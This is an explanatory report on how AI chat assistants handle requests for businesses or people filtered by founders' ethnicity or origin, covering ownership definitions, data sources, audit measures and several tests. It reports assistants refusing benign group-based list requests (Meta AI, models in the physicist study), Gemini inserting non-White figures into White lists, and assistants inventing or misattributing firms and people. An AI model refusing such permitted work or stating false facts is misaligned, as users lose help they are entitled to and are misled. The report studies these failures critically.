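# Asking AI assistants for businesses and people by the founders' ethnicity or origin: accuracy, refusals and fairness

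## What a request by founders' ethnicity or origin asks of an assistant

A group-constrained request is a request for businesses or people that names the ethnic group or origin their founders, owners or members must have. Examples include asking an AI chat assistant such as ChatGPT for "Black-owned restaurants near me" or "startups with a Latina founder". The assistant usually replies with a list, and the quality of that list depends on facts about private people that no public record fully covers. There is little research on how well assistants handle such requests. The most detailed experiment so far concerns physicists, not founders, so its results may not fully apply to businesses.

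To correctly answer the request "List ten Black-founded fintech firms in the United States", an assistant has to name ten fintech (financial technology) firms, such as payment apps or online lenders, that exist. It also has to be right about who founded each firm and how those founders identify. A well-funded startup will usually publish its founders' names, but a two-person lender may not. American company registers hold names and addresses but generally not race, so they usually can't confirm how founders identify. If an assistant got each of these three points right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, only about 73 in 100 entries would be right on all three.

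### Founded, owned and led

A firm's founders stay the same, but it gets new owners when shares change hands and a new leader when the board appoints another chief executive. The distinction hardly matters in a family restaurant, where the same people usually fill every role, but it starts to matter within a few years in a startup that raises money from investors.

Ownership has a standard definition. NMSDC's *Definition of an MBE* lists the criteria that the National Minority Supplier Development Council uses to certify a "minority business enterprise" as a supplier to large American companies. Members of a recognized minority group must own, operate and control at least 51 percent of the business. They must be US citizens and take an active part in daily management, and a minority owner must serve as president or chief executive. The US Census Bureau also uses a 51 percent threshold in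 its statistics, according to its *Asian American and Pacific Islander Heritage Month* graphic. A firm that a Black partner and a White partner own equally is therefore not Black-owned in this sense, though most people would call it Black-founded.

Raising venture capital makes these labels less likely to coincide. In Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the share records of startups that use Carta's software, the median founding team holds about 56 percent of the company after the seed round, the first substantial sale of shares to investors, and 36 percent after the next round, Series A. A company whose founders are all Black and hold that median stake after Series A is therefore Black-founded and probably Black-led, but it fails the 51 percent test unless enough of its investors are also Black. If only one of two equal founders is Black, that founder holds about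 28 percent after a typical seed round.

NMSDC (2024) guidelines allow some of these firms to be certified as "minority controlled" companies. Minority investors may hold as little as 25 percent of the equity if they can appoint most of the board and minority managers still run the business from day to day. NMSDC's *Growth Initiative Certification* lists the construction group MasTec and the media company Urban One among the certified firms. Even the 25 percent minimum would exclude many startups, because by Series B, the round after Series A, the median founding team holds 27.3 percent of the equity in AI companies and 21.8 percent in others, by Carta's figures.

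An assistant that treats "founded", "owned" and "led" as synonyms will return firms that don't meet the user's condition. The Plug's *Potentially Useful, but Error-Prone* reported that in early 2023 ChatGPT gave different results for Black-owned and Black-led businesses. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a careful researcher's results would also differ somewhat between the two labels.

"Founded by" is also ambiguous, because no official rule sets how many of the founders must belong to the group. About 36 percent of the startups that joined Carta's records as new companies in 2025 had a solo founder, so the question can arise for nearly two thirds of them. A company with one Black co-founder out of three may suit a journalist looking for people to interview, but not an investor whose fund has a stricter mandate. Anyone who tests an assistant has to set the threshold before scoring the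 list.

Requests by origin are also ambiguous. "Nigerian founders" can mean people born in Nigeria, citizens of Nigeria, or Americans with Nigerian parents. Official figures help only with the first meaning. Immigrants owned 19.1 percent of American firms with employees in 2022, according to USAFacts' *How many US businesses are owned by immigrants?*, but that figure includes immigrants of every ethnicity. Certification can also mislead, because NMSDC does not count owners who are permanent residents but not citizens. A Lagos-born green-card holder who owns an entire company therefore cannot get it certified, even though it is Black-owned by any ordinary standard.

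### Where the facts about founders come from

Certification gives the strongest evidence about a single firm. NMSDC's *Certification Process* describes a document review that may also involve interviews and site visits. Applicants supply proof of citizenship and ethnicity, formation papers and two years of tax filings, and they renew their certification every year. The council requires documents under both its general definition, which depends on how the owner identifies, and its 2024 guidelines for minority-controlled companies, which require at least 25 percent ancestry from a listed group.

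Few minority-owned firms are certified. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts NMSDC's network at 12,000 certified businesses, and the Census Bureau (2024) counted 1.3 million minority-owned firms with employees in 2022. The certified firms would be under 1 percent of that total, so a searcher can infer almost nothing from a missing certificate. Many owners have little reason to apply, since the certificate mainly helps firms that want to sell to big corporations and governments, and the fee runs from $270 to $1,700.

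Profile tags are cheaper and less strictly checked. A business can mark itself Black-owned, Latino-owned, Asian-owned or Indigenous-owned on Google's search and map pages, and can remove the mark at any time, according to Google's *Manage your business attributes*. Google usually reviews an edit in about ten minutes, which leaves little time to check an owner's documents. Online shops based in the United States can also identify themselves this way, according to Google's *Add business identity attributes to Merchant Center*. Crunchbase, a widely used startup database, lets companies add tags to their profiles that distinguish founders from leaders, such as "Black Founded" and "Black Led", according to Pledge 1%'s *Crunchbase Case Study* (2024).

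Only 2 to 3 percent of the American companies in Crunchbase carry any diversity tag, according to the economist Emmanuel Yimfor's presentation of his paper *The Invisible Majority* (2025). The paper identified 8,564 Black founders of American startups in the database and found only 1,077 of them, or 12.6 percent, at companies whose tags indicated Black leadership.

The tagged founders are also unrepresentative. About 73 percent had raised outside money, compared with 25 percent of the untagged founders, and they had raised an average of $11.7 million, compared with $1.9 million. Much of the difference comes from investors. Five organizations helped launch the tagging program in 2020 and encouraged the companies they had funded to register, and their backing raised the chance of a tag by 67.5 percentage points. A list of "Black-founded startups" that relies on these tags will therefore favor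 well-connected companies that have already raised money, even if every entry is correct.

To find the other 87 percent, Yimfor used software and then manual checks. The software classified 174,347 founders from profile photographs and names, and flagged about 6,400 as possibly Black. Research assistants removed the false matches, then searched the remaining founders and found about 2,100 more Black ones using news reports, crowd-sourced lists, membership of affinity groups and attendance at historically Black colleges. Using names alone would have worked badly, since classifiers based on surnames miss more than 70 percent of Black Americans. The procedure identifies perceived ethnicity, the ethnicity that people or software would guess, which may differ from how a person identifies. In a test on photographs of Black faces, the software's output correlated at 0.94 with other people's perception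 and at 0.86 with the subjects' own account. The dataset is also not strictly limited to founders, because it includes anyone whom Crunchbase lists as a founder, co-founder or chief executive.

Magazine roundups and local directories mix all this with word of mouth and seldom specify which sense of "owned" they use. They are also the easiest pages for an assistant to find.

### How many firms each group owns

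The Census Bureau publishes totals without names, so its data show what share of firms each group owns but cannot supply a list. It surveys businesses that have employees. For those without employees, it links the owners to existing administrative and census records (Census Bureau, 2025). The newest figures came out on December 3, 2026 (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Releases New Data on Characteristics of Employer and Nonemployer Business*, 2026). The shares for 2024 below come from The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Blacks Own Less Than 4 Percent of All U.S. Firms With Employees* (2026), and those for the two smallest groups come from the Bureau's release of the year before.

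| Owners | Firms with employees | Firms without employees | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 78.7% | 72.8% | 2024 |
| Asian | 12.7% | 9.7% | 2024 |
| Hispanic | 9.2% | 18.7% | 2024 |
| Black | 3.7% | 14.7% | 2024 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2023 |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2023 |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent, mainly because the census treats Hispanic origin separately from race, so one firm can count as both Hispanic-owned and White-owned.

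The share of firms that are Black-owned depends on which firms are counted. Black-owned firms make up 3.7 percent of the 6 million firms with employees and 14.7 percent of the 32 million without, or about 13 percent overall. Among restaurant firms the share is 16 percent, according to the National Restaurant Association's *New Association report provides a demographic profile of restaurant owners* (2026). In Yimfor's data, Black people make up 4.9 percent of startup founders. This is perhaps the closest figure for the fintech request, though it is one researcher's estimate of perceived race and covers every kind of startup. In 2024 the average Black-owned firm with employees took in about $1.3 million and the average White-owned one about $3.9 million, so a list of the largest firms would probably include fewer Black-owned ones than a random sample would.

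### How an assistant builds the list

A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. When the model answers from training alone, it writes the list piece by piece, choosing each piece from likely continuations of the request and the names already written, rather than filtering a table of firms by founder. Companies that often appeared near phrases like "Black-owned" in the training text come first. Further down the list, where the training text contained less relevant information, the model may invent a name that sounds like a fintech firm or list a real firm with the wrong founder. The choice among continuations normally involves some chance, so the same request can produce different lists. The model's information also stops at the date of the training text, so a restaurant that changed hands last spring may still be listed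 under its old owner.

With web search, the assistant turns the request into one or more search queries, and the software adds text from the resulting pages to the model's input. The model then writes its list from that text and what it learned in training. The user gets more recent facts and links to check, but the list depends on how the assistant worded the query and which pages ranked high. If the top result is a three-year-old roundup of Black-owned lenders, the answer may repeat it, including lenders that have since closed or that are Black-owned only by a loose definition. A more careful assistant could search again for each firm and look for a founder's own statement, though this would take many more queries.

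It is hard to say how much web search changes answers about businesses, because the available comparison is about scientists. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked 22 language models to recommend physicists and checked the names against the publication records of the American Physical Society. They ran the requests with and without web search for two of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, both now dated. The share of names that matched real physicists was high without search and rose only a little, if at all, with it. With search, the lists generally varied more from one run to the next, and they became less diverse in perceived gender and ethnicity. Flash also returned a usable list less often with search.

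Those searches asked for leading experts, specialists in a field or decade, junior or senior researchers, or people similar to a given person, and none asked for members of an ethnic group. Physicists also leave many publications in a model's training text, while most restaurants leave nothing comparable. So search could well help more with small businesses, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

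### Measuring a list

An audit is a systematic outside test of a system's answers against a stated standard. Suppose an auditor sends the fintech request and gets ten names. Eight of the firms exist, six of those have a Black founder, and five of those six are in fintech. A directory that the auditor trusts lists 40 firms that meet the whole request, including these five.

| Measure | What the auditor divides | Result |
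|---|---|---|
| Existence accuracy | real firms by firms listed | 8/10 = 80% |
| Attribute accuracy | firms with a Black founder by firms listed | 6/10 = 60% |
| Full accuracy | firms that meet every condition by firms listed | 5/10 = 50% |
| Coverage | qualifying firms listed by qualifying firms in the directory | 5/40 = 12.5% |

Attribute accuracy depends on the denominator. An auditor who counted only the eight real firms would report 6/8, or 75 percent, for the same answer. Because the request is for ten names out of 40, coverage can't exceed 25 percent.

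The choice of reference record matters more than either. A list of Black founders drawn at random from Yimfor's 8,564 would be entirely correct, but its attribute accuracy would be only around 13 percent if scored against Crunchbase's voluntary tags, because the tags leave out the rest. Scoring can also accept false answers. Espín-Noboa and Méndez counted a name as real if any physicist in the records shared it, to avoid rejecting real people. A similar rule for businesses would accept an invented company with a generic name if any registered firm had the same name.

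Consistency is the overlap between two lists given for the same request. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of names on both lists divided by the number of different names across the two. Two ten-name lists that share four names contain 16 different names, so their index is 4/16 = 0.25. They would have to share at least seven names for the index to exceed 0.5. A high index does not prove that the lists are good, since an assistant can repeat the same wrong names every day.

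A refusal is an assistant's explicit statement that it will not give the list. The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of responses, so it depends on how both are counted. Espín-Noboa and Méndez allowed up to three attempts per query and counted refusals over all of them. A model could therefore decline twice, comply on the third try, and be rated as both refusing often and eventually being useful. They did not count garbled or empty output as refusal.

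The remaining two measures describe the mix of groups on a list. Diversity captures how evenly the list is spread over the groups, whatever their share of the population. With k groups, and p standing for each group's share of the list, it is the normalized Shannon entropy:

diversity = −(sum of p × log p) / log k

It runs from 0, when every entry belongs to one group, to 1, when all groups have equal shares. Parity compares the list with a reference population instead. If q is each group's share of that population, then

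parity = 1 − ½ × (sum of |p − q|)

and a value of 1 means that the list mirrors the population exactly. The groups must not overlap, so an auditor cannot feed in the census percentages as they stand. Splitting firms into "Black-owned" and "all others" avoids the problem.

Suppose a group owns 3 percent of firms, close to the real figure for Black-owned firms with employees, and a user asks for ten firms from that group. The assistant returns ten correct ones. The group's share is 1 on the list and 0.03 in the population, a difference of 0.97. Everyone else's share is 0 on the list and 0.97 in the population, also a difference of 0.97. Half the sum of these differences is 0.97, so parity is 1 − 0.97, or 0.03. The list is exactly what the user asked for, but its score is close to the worst possible. The parity of a list drawn from a single group always equals that group's share of the reference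 population, so the same ten firms would score 0.16 against a population where the group owns 16 percent, as Black owners do among restaurant firms.

Parity therefore has no use as a grade for group-constrained requests. It belongs with the default list, the one an assistant gives when the request names no group, and even there short lists make it behave oddly:

| Ten-name list, group with 3% of firms | Diversity | Parity |
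|---|---|---|
| No firm from the group | 0 | 0.97 |
| One firm from the group | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Five firms from the group | 1 | 0.53 |
| Ten firms from the group | 0 | 0.03 |

On a list of ten, leaving out a group that makes up 3 percent of the population gives the best parity score, because zero is closer to 3 percent than one in ten is. A list of a hundred can match the population's mix much more closely. Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked for a hundred names when they tested whether instructions about gender or ethnicity changed who appeared.

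## Small tests of requests that name a group

Nobody appears to have applied these measures systematically to lists of founders. Most of the direct evidence comes from journalists and other users who typed a few questions into a chat assistant and published the responses. Such tests can show that a failure happens but not how often, and they seldom show whether the group named in the request caused it.

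### Black tech companies in ChatGPT

The test closest to this report's subject is also one of the oldest. In early 2023, two reporters at The Plug asked ChatGPT about Black founders and their companies. Their first question was "What are the top Black tech companies?" In one version, they also asked ChatGPT to explain how it measured "top" and what it counted as a Black tech company. The two versions produced different lists, with some companies on both.

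The reporters concluded that wording matters. It may, but two lists aren't enough to establish that, because chance alone can make them differ. Suppose each list had ten names and they shared four. If two runs of the same question also shared about four, the new wording would have made no difference. To find out, the reporters needed to ask each version several times, and they did not report doing so. The same doubt applies to the different results they got for "Black-owned" and "Black-led".

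ChatGPT wrongly described HBCUvc as a venture capital firm. It is an organization that helps students at historically Black colleges and universities get into the venture capital industry. The entry would pass a check of existence accuracy because HBCUvc is real, but it would mislead a founder looking for investment.

The Plug also asked ChatGPT for the pros and cons of using it to learn about Black businesses. The answer left out the risk of false information, even though the opening screen of every new chat included a warning about it. According to the same screen, ChatGPT had limited knowledge of events after 2021, so a company founded in 2022 was unlikely to appear on either list.

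Asmelash Teka, a research fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the reporters about a test of his own. Teka lives in Berlin and comes from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. ChatGPT answered his questions about Berlin accurately but gave wrong answers about Tigray. He could tell because he already knew the answers, but "usually when you're searching, you're asking about stuff you don't know." Teka asked about places, but the problem is at least as bad for someone looking for a Black-owned accounting firm in an unfamiliar city. That user knows neither the firms nor their owners, so they can't tell a wrong entry from a right one by looking at it.

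OpenAI has since replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times, and assistants can now search the web, so the HBCUvc error is not evidence that a current assistant would repeat it.

### Requests for women

Two physicians, Shikha Jain and Vineet Arora, described a more obvious failure in *ChatGPT Thinks Doctors Are Male* (Ms. Magazine, 2024). While looking for speakers for the 2024 Women in Medicine Summit, they asked ChatGPT for prominent women physicians, and its list began with Elizabeth Blackwell, who qualified in the nineteenth century. When they asked for living women, the first two names were Siddhartha Mukherjee and Atul Gawande, both men. The list still included a man when they replaced "prominent" with "famous". When they asked for female doctors on television, the first two names were again men, Sanjay Gupta and Mehmet Oz.

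Each time, the physicians also made the same request for male doctors, and ChatGPT named five without trouble. This comparison suggests that the group named did matter, which makes the test better evidence than a single odd answer. But the physicians made only a few requests, and those concerned gender and medicine. For founders' ethnicity, the test is only an example of how a list can fail.

ChatGPT noted that the men it listed were not women, introducing Gupta with the words "Although not a female doctor", so missing information does not explain the failure. The model probably wrote the famous name first and the description afterwards, so an accurate description had to contradict the request. Jain and Arora noticed that the answers improved within a few months.

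Only one of these early tests involved women founders. Web Summit's *What Dall-e and ChatGPT reveal about gender bias in tech* describes requests for the name of an imaginary woman founder and chief executive, so there was nothing to check for accuracy. GPT-3 gave the names Alexis Chen, Samantha Patel and Dr Aisha Khan. Its successor, GPT-4, gave names such as Emily Parker, Elizabeth Sinclair and Elizabeth Montgomery. The perceived ethnicity of the names seems to have shifted between the two models, though a handful of names is weak evidence.

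### The same request for four groups

In February 2024 Google apologized after Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures and refused to show White people. Fox News Digital then gave Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT the same requests about White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people, and published the answers in Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*. The Washington Times (2024) had reported the results by February 26.

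Two of the five requests were for text instead of pictures. One was for each group's achievements and the other for the group's most significant people in American history.

| Assistant | Achievements | Significant people in American history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | White: a caution, then a list with many non-White people. Other groups: answered | White: a list that included Black Americans. Other groups: answered |
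| Meta AI | Refused for all four groups | White: refused. Other groups: answered |
| Copilot | Answered for all four groups | Answered for all four groups |
| ChatGPT | Answered for all four groups | Answered for all four groups |

There were 32 answers, counting one for each combination of assistant, request and group. Five were refusals, all from Meta AI. Two more, both from Gemini, were lists that included people who were not White when the request named White people. By Fox Business' count, half the figures on Gemini's list of White achievements were not White, including Nelson Mandela, Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. Gemini's list of significant White Americans included King, Rosa Parks, Toni Morrison and Oprah Winfrey.

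Meta AI's refusals depended on the request. It refused to list achievements for any of the four groups, giving the reason that it could not do so "based on race or ethnicity". When asked for significant people, it answered for Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans but refused for White Americans, on the ground that whiteness is a social construct that people have used to marginalize others. ChatGPT answered every request, but it called the achievements of Black people "remarkable" in the face of discrimination and used blander language about the other three groups.

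It is unclear how much of this was due to the group named, because Fox did not report how many times it ran each request and acknowledged that answers can differ even when the question is the same. If Meta AI refused half of all such requests at random, whatever the group, it would refuse for White people and answer for the other three groups in one round out of 16, which is unlikely but possible. Meta AI's stated reason was specific to White people, which counts against chance, though a model's explanation of its own refusal is not a reliable account of what caused it. Chance is a less likely explanation for Gemini's results, because only the lists for White people went wrong, in both requests, and its answers to the picture requests were uneven in the same direction.

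Aperfect record in a test this small is also limited evidence of reliability. Copilot answered all eight text requests, but an assistant that fails on 31 percent of such requests would still have about a one in twenty chance of answering all eight.

None of the requests mentioned a business. The people were far more famous than most founders, so Gemini can't have put King on a list of White Americans for lack of information about him. A list that misclassified the founders of a two-person lender might look just as wrong, but missing information would be the first cause to suspect. An assistant that balked at White historical figures might also have balked at "White-owned restaurants", but Fox did not try that request.

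### Recommendations that nobody asked for

An assistant can also mention the owners' ethnicity unprompted. *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (Egede, Al Haque and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with ChatBlackGPT, a chatbot that Black technologists launched in June 2024 for questions about Black communities and the African diaspora. The prompts came from CultureBank, a dataset that pairs cultural descriptions from Reddit and TikTok with questions. The researchers asked both assistants the 271 questions related to Black people and the African diaspora, 130 from Reddit and 141 from TikTok. They present the comparison as being about travel, though one of the questions they discuss is about student life at historically Black colleges.

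ChatBlackGPT consistently suggested supporting Black-owned businesses, whoever was asking. ChatGPT made similar suggestions only when the question came from a Black user, such as a Black woman who wanted advice tailored to her culture. If this difference is real, ChatGPT took the user's own ethnicity as a reason to bring up the owner's. But the evidence is limited. Software scored the answers for readability and tone, while the finding about businesses comes from three researchers who read and coded the answers to just four of the 271 prompts.

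ChatBlackGPT gave more specific literature, locations and notable figures than ChatGPT, whose answers stayed general. The findings include no count of how often either assistant named a particular business, and the researchers reported no check that the places and resources in the answers were real or fitted the description. Specific answers are more useful if they are right but leave more room for error, so the comparison doesn't show which assistant is more accurate.

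ChatGPT's answers sometimes left out the group named in the question. When a question mentioned a Black woman, the answer might contain neither "Black" nor "woman", and ChatGPT described meeting Black communities as "engaging with the locals". Egede and colleagues did not test requests such as one for Black-owned restaurants, where the same omission would remove the condition the user cared about.

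### Newer assistants

No one seems to have published even an informal test of how current assistants handle requests for Latino, Indigenous, immigrant or African founders, or for businesses by national origin, such as "Canadian-owned". The 2026 tests cover either ethnic groups or businesses, but not both together.

Later models still invented people. In 2026 the AI Hallucinations Project, a student project at the City University of New York, asked GPT-5, Gemini and Claude plain questions about Black American and Puerto Rican history and checked the answers against archives such as the Schomburg Center for Research in Black Culture. The project's *Final White Paper* describes a public database of 147 errors, with categories that include misattribution, omission and "Invented Figure", the historical equivalent of a made-up founder. The white paper does not give the number of correct answers,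 so the error rate cannot be calculated. GPT-5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

An earlier, smaller test had similar results. The Black history educator Ernest Crim III put 11 questions to five models and graded them "probably a C", according to Proof News' *TikTok Teacher Ernest Crim III Gives AI Models a “C” In Black History*. Some models had trouble identifying Charlotte Ray, the first Black woman to become a lawyer in the United States. Proof News acknowledged that the test was limited to 55 responses and a single rater.

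AI assistants also still make errors about real organizations, like the one about HBCUvc. *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the company Searchable queried ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini more than 13,000 times about 165 London businesses. Searchable compared the answers on services, contact details and staffing with official LinkedIn profiles and the British company register. The assistants stated at least one false fact about half of the small and medium-sized firms and 32 percent of the large ones.

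These figures may not be as bad as they sound. The test averaged about 80 answers per business. If errors were independent, an error rate of just under 1 percent per answer would give half the businesses at least one false fact. Errors about the same firm probably repeat, so the real rate could be much higher. The gap between small and large firms is more useful, provided both got a similar number of queries. Most minority-owned firms are small, so users who ask for them may see more errors regardless of how the assistant handles the word "Black" or "Latino". Searchable did not break down the results by owner.

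WebMax Canada (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion with 16 Canadian businesses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were generally very accurate once they had identified the right business, but had more trouble where public information was old or conflicting. This accuracy finding excludes cases where an assistant misses a firm or confuses it with another. Ownership information can also go out of date. WebMax Canada and Searchable are both vendors, and neither asked who the owners were.

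AI assistants can leave small firms out, which is a separate problem from describing them wrongly. MobileSyrup's *ChatGPT regularly ignores small Canadian businesses in searches* (2026) covers a study in which AI searches for places to shop, dine or get a specialist service mentioned independent businesses less than half the time. "Independent" does not mean Canadian-owned, since a big chain can be Canadian too. But if an assistant started from a similar list and removed the foreign chains, a user looking for Canadian-owned shops would still miss many of them.

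There is even less evidence about the uneven refusals of 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Fox's text requests on current assistants, and the controlled counts of refusals come from requests for physicists.

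## Experiments that ask for people of a named ethnic group

Espín-Noboa and Méndez built LLMScholarBench to test language models as recommenders of scientists. They asked 22 models for 100 leading physicists, then repeated the request with an ethnic group added. Naming a group generally led to more refusals and fewer names that matched real physicists, and accuracy fell most when the request was for Black names. It is less clear how these results apply to someone looking for a Black-owned business.

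### The wording of the requests

The experiment extends a 2025 audit of six models, which Espín-Noboa and Méndez wrote with four colleagues. Espín-Noboa told Computer Weekly that the audits began as a way to find out how much information language models held about people and whether the models were biased.

All the requests used a template that began "Compile a list of leading scientists in the field of physics", limited the list to people who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS), and then gave the criteria for that request. The template also told the model to check each scientist against the criteria, reason through the match, avoid duplicates and return the names in a machine-readable format, so the prompts were more careful than most users would write.

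Espín-Noboa and Méndez's plain prompt asked for the top 100 experts, and 12 other versions changed the criteria. Four versions each asked only for scientists of one ethnic group (Asian, Black, Latino or White), and a fifth asked for equal representation of the groups. Another four concerned gender, two asked for scientists with more or fewer than 1,000 citations, and one asked for a diverse list without specifying the kind of diversity.

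The ethnic versions asked for scientists' names that people would associate with a group, not for scientists who identify as members of it. The models' replies repeat the wording as "perceived white names" and "perceived black names". This matches the scoring, in which the researchers also inferred ethnicity from names, but few users would ask for it. A Black physicist called Robert Williams belongs on a list of Black physicists, but arguably not on a list of physicists with Black-sounding names. A model that took the instruction literally would leave out many of the people a user wanted.

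The experiment's main advantage over the small tests by journalists is repetition. Twenty of the models received each request twice a day for 31 days, from December 19, 2025 to January 18, 2026. Each ethnic version was therefore sent 62 times to each model and 1,240 times in total, so a single odd answer has little influence. The two Gemini models received each request fewer than 20 times, over ten days in October 2025.

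The 1,240 queries provide less information than 1,240 independent observations would, because a model gives similar answers when the same request is repeated. Across the tasks that named no group, consecutive lists from the same model had an average Jaccard index of 0.31, equivalent to two lists of 100 names with about 47 in common. For a claim about language models in general, the relevant sample is 22 models from eight families.

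The model families tested included Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok. None of the models came from Anthropic. The two from OpenAI were gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, rather than the models behind ChatGPT. Companies have since released much stronger models than any in the test.

### What happened when the request named a group

Even with no group named, only about 85 percent of queries for 100 physicists produced a usable list within three attempts, compared with 98 percent of queries for five. On average, 18 percent of the names on the longer lists were repeats. Across all tasks that named no group, existence accuracy averaged 82 percent, ranging from 63 percent for one Qwen model to 93 percent for DeepSeek V3.1.

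When the request specified an ethnic group, AI assistants refused more often, a smaller share of their responses were usable lists, and a smaller share of the people listed were real. The table compares the main versions of the request with the plain one.

| Criteria for the 100 physicists | Existence accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Black names only | Largest drop among the ethnic versions | 0 if the model complies fully |
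| Asian, Latino or White names only | Smaller drop, if any | 0 if the model complies fully |
| Equal numbers from each ethnic group | Lower | Higher for ethnicity, little change for gender |
| Equal numbers by gender | Lower | Higher for gender, little change for ethnicity |
| Women only | Among the lowest of all versions | Higher for ethnicity |
| Men only | Little change | Little change for ethnicity |
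| A "diverse" list | Lower | Higher for gender only |

Espín-Noboa and Méndez show these changes in charts without printing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. They have released the data, so other researchers could calculate both.

Accuracy was lowest in requests for Black names, women and scientists with few citations, and it stayed high for men. So naming a group doesn't seem to be enough to cause a large drop. The models may have had less training text about people in the three low-scoring categories.

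A list of real physicists can still include people who are not of the requested ethnicity. The researchers report no accuracy figure for ethnicity, but they conclude that specific instructions produce the requested mix. They base this on software that guesses ethnicity from names and has a reported F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). An overall score like this can hide poor results for one group. Surname classifiers often miss Black Americans, for example, although the software in this experiment may do better.

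Such errors could badly distort the diversity scores. Suppose a model is asked for Black physicists and returns 100, all of them Black, but the software labels 70 of them White. The list's diversity score should be 0 but would be about 0.4, so the list would look fairly mixed, as if the model had ignored much of the request.

The experiment does measure how often the names met other conditions. When the request specified a field of physics, an average of 53 percent of the names belonged to physicists who had published in that field. The figure was 77 percent for physicists active in a given decade and 49 percent for those at a given career stage. These scores come from different tasks and depend on what the APS records contain, but they are all below the 82 percent of names that belonged to real physicists. The models often named a real physicist who did not fit the request. A user who asks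 for Black-founded fintech firms may similarly get real companies in the wrong industry, whether or not the founders are Black.

### Asking for balance

Asking for equal numbers by ethnicity or by gender made the lists more diverse in the trait named, without changing the other much. The general request for diversity only brought in more women, and it made the lists somewhat less accurate. If business requests work the same way, an investor who asks an assistant for "diverse founders" might get more women without much change in the ethnic mix.

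The women-only request is an exception because it named only gender, yet raised ethnic diversity more than any other gender version of the request. Espín-Noboa and Méndez call this surprising. The increase may reflect a real change in who appeared, or partly a change in which names the software could classify, since the diversity score leaves out names of unknown ethnicity and names that match no APS author.

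Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how often it chooses less likely words, barely changed the diversity of its lists. The researchers tried seven temperatures for each model and used the most accurate practical one in the main experiment. At higher temperatures, the names varied more from one run to the next and the lists were less often usable, but the mix of groups stayed about the same. Asking a chat assistant to try again probably also produces different names with a similar mix, so a user who wants a different mix has to request it.

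### The refusals

The published examples include refusals of both the White and the Black versions. One model called it "deeply problematic and unethical" to ask for "perceived white names". Another would not look for "perceived black names" because "names are not reliable indicators of a person's background". A third described the same criterion as racial profiling.

These objections are largely about guessing race from a name. Someone who asks for Black-owned restaurants wants owners who identify as Black, and many of those owners advertise it, so the objection about names doesn't apply. But another refusal in the paper rejected "racial or ethnic filtering" of people in general, which would rule out lists of founders too. The experiment can't separate the two objections because every ethnic version used perceived names. A second set of prompts asking for "Black physicists" would have shown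 how much of the resistance came from the wording.

The physicist experiment could in principle show whether refusals as uneven as Meta AI's in Fox's test are common. But Espín-Noboa and Méndez do not rank the four groups by refusals in their discussion, and a few quoted examples are not enough to answer the question.

The refusal scores are also hard to interpret, because for some models they cannot be the share of responses that were refusals. Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.91 across the tasks, yet it eventually returned a usable list for practically every query. Each query allowed up to three attempts and ended when the model returned a usable list, so at most two-thirds of its responses (0.67) could have been refusals. The plain request for 100 physicists scores 0.49, which, read as a share, would mean that about half of all responses were refusals even when the request named no group.

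The published score may cover only unsuccessful responses, or the detection method may have counted some responses as refusals when they weren't. Software searched the responses for 39 terms, including "sorry" and "cannot" but also "because" and "promote". Some of the published examples of refusals are passages of a model's reasoning that don't decline the request. In one, the model has no internet access and the reasoning is about whether to approximate an answer. Whatever the reason, 0.49 is not good evidence that half of all requests for physicists fail.

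The increase under ethnic conditions is more credible than the level, because the researchers used the same method throughout. However, a request about perceived race may lead a model to write more about whether to comply, and longer deliberation is more likely to contain one of the 39 terms. The share of usable lists avoids this problem and also fell, though Espín-Noboa and Méndez describe the declines across all their altered requests as modest.

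Other software sorted the refusals by reason, comparing each with sample sentences. Ethical objections made up a larger share of refusals when the request asked for a particular mix of people. But the software labelled about 40 percent of the refusals "contradictory request", even though asking for a list of Asian physicists isn't contradictory. That label fits a different task, in which the researchers asked for physicists similar to Kamala Harris or Emmanuel Macron. The software had to put nearly every refusal into one of a few categories, so some of the labels may mean little.

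Models that refused at first often complied on a later attempt, which the researchers interpret as instability rather than principle. A chat user normally sees only the first response. For the plain request, 85 percent succeeded within three attempts, so the first-attempt rate could be anywhere from 47 to 85 percent if each model's chance of success stayed the same between attempts. Some failures wouldn't matter in a chat, because the researchers rejected lists that broke the required format even when a person could have read them.

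Complying can be worse than refusing when nobody qualifies. About half of the requests for physicists resembling a politician eventually produced a usable list, although the request made no sense. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more of these requests, but Flash did not. A similar case for businesses is a narrow request, such as one for Samoan-owned insurance brokers in a small town. If there are none, an assistant that always fills the list will include firms that don't qualify or don't exist.

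### What counted as accurate

A name counted as accurate if it matched an author in the APS records, even if that author did not belong to the ethnic group named in the request. A model that answered the request for Black names with 100 famous White physicists would have scored close to 100 percent.

A name outside the records counted as an error even if it belonged to a real physicist. This is usually fair, because the request was for people who had published in APS journals. But naming a real physicist who hadn't is different from inventing someone, and a user might not mind it. The records also end in 2020, so a physicist who first published in an APS journal in 2022 counted as an error despite meeting the request.

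Incomplete records can distort the comparison between groups if they cover some groups better than others. Suppose 95 percent of the names on both the White and the Black list are real. If the records contain 95 percent of the real people on the White list and 75 percent of those on the Black list, the scores will be about 90 and 71 percent. The 19-point gap would come entirely from the records. Nobody has shown that coverage differs this much, but it could easily differ somewhat, for example if the Black physicists on the lists tended to be younger or to publish elsewhere.

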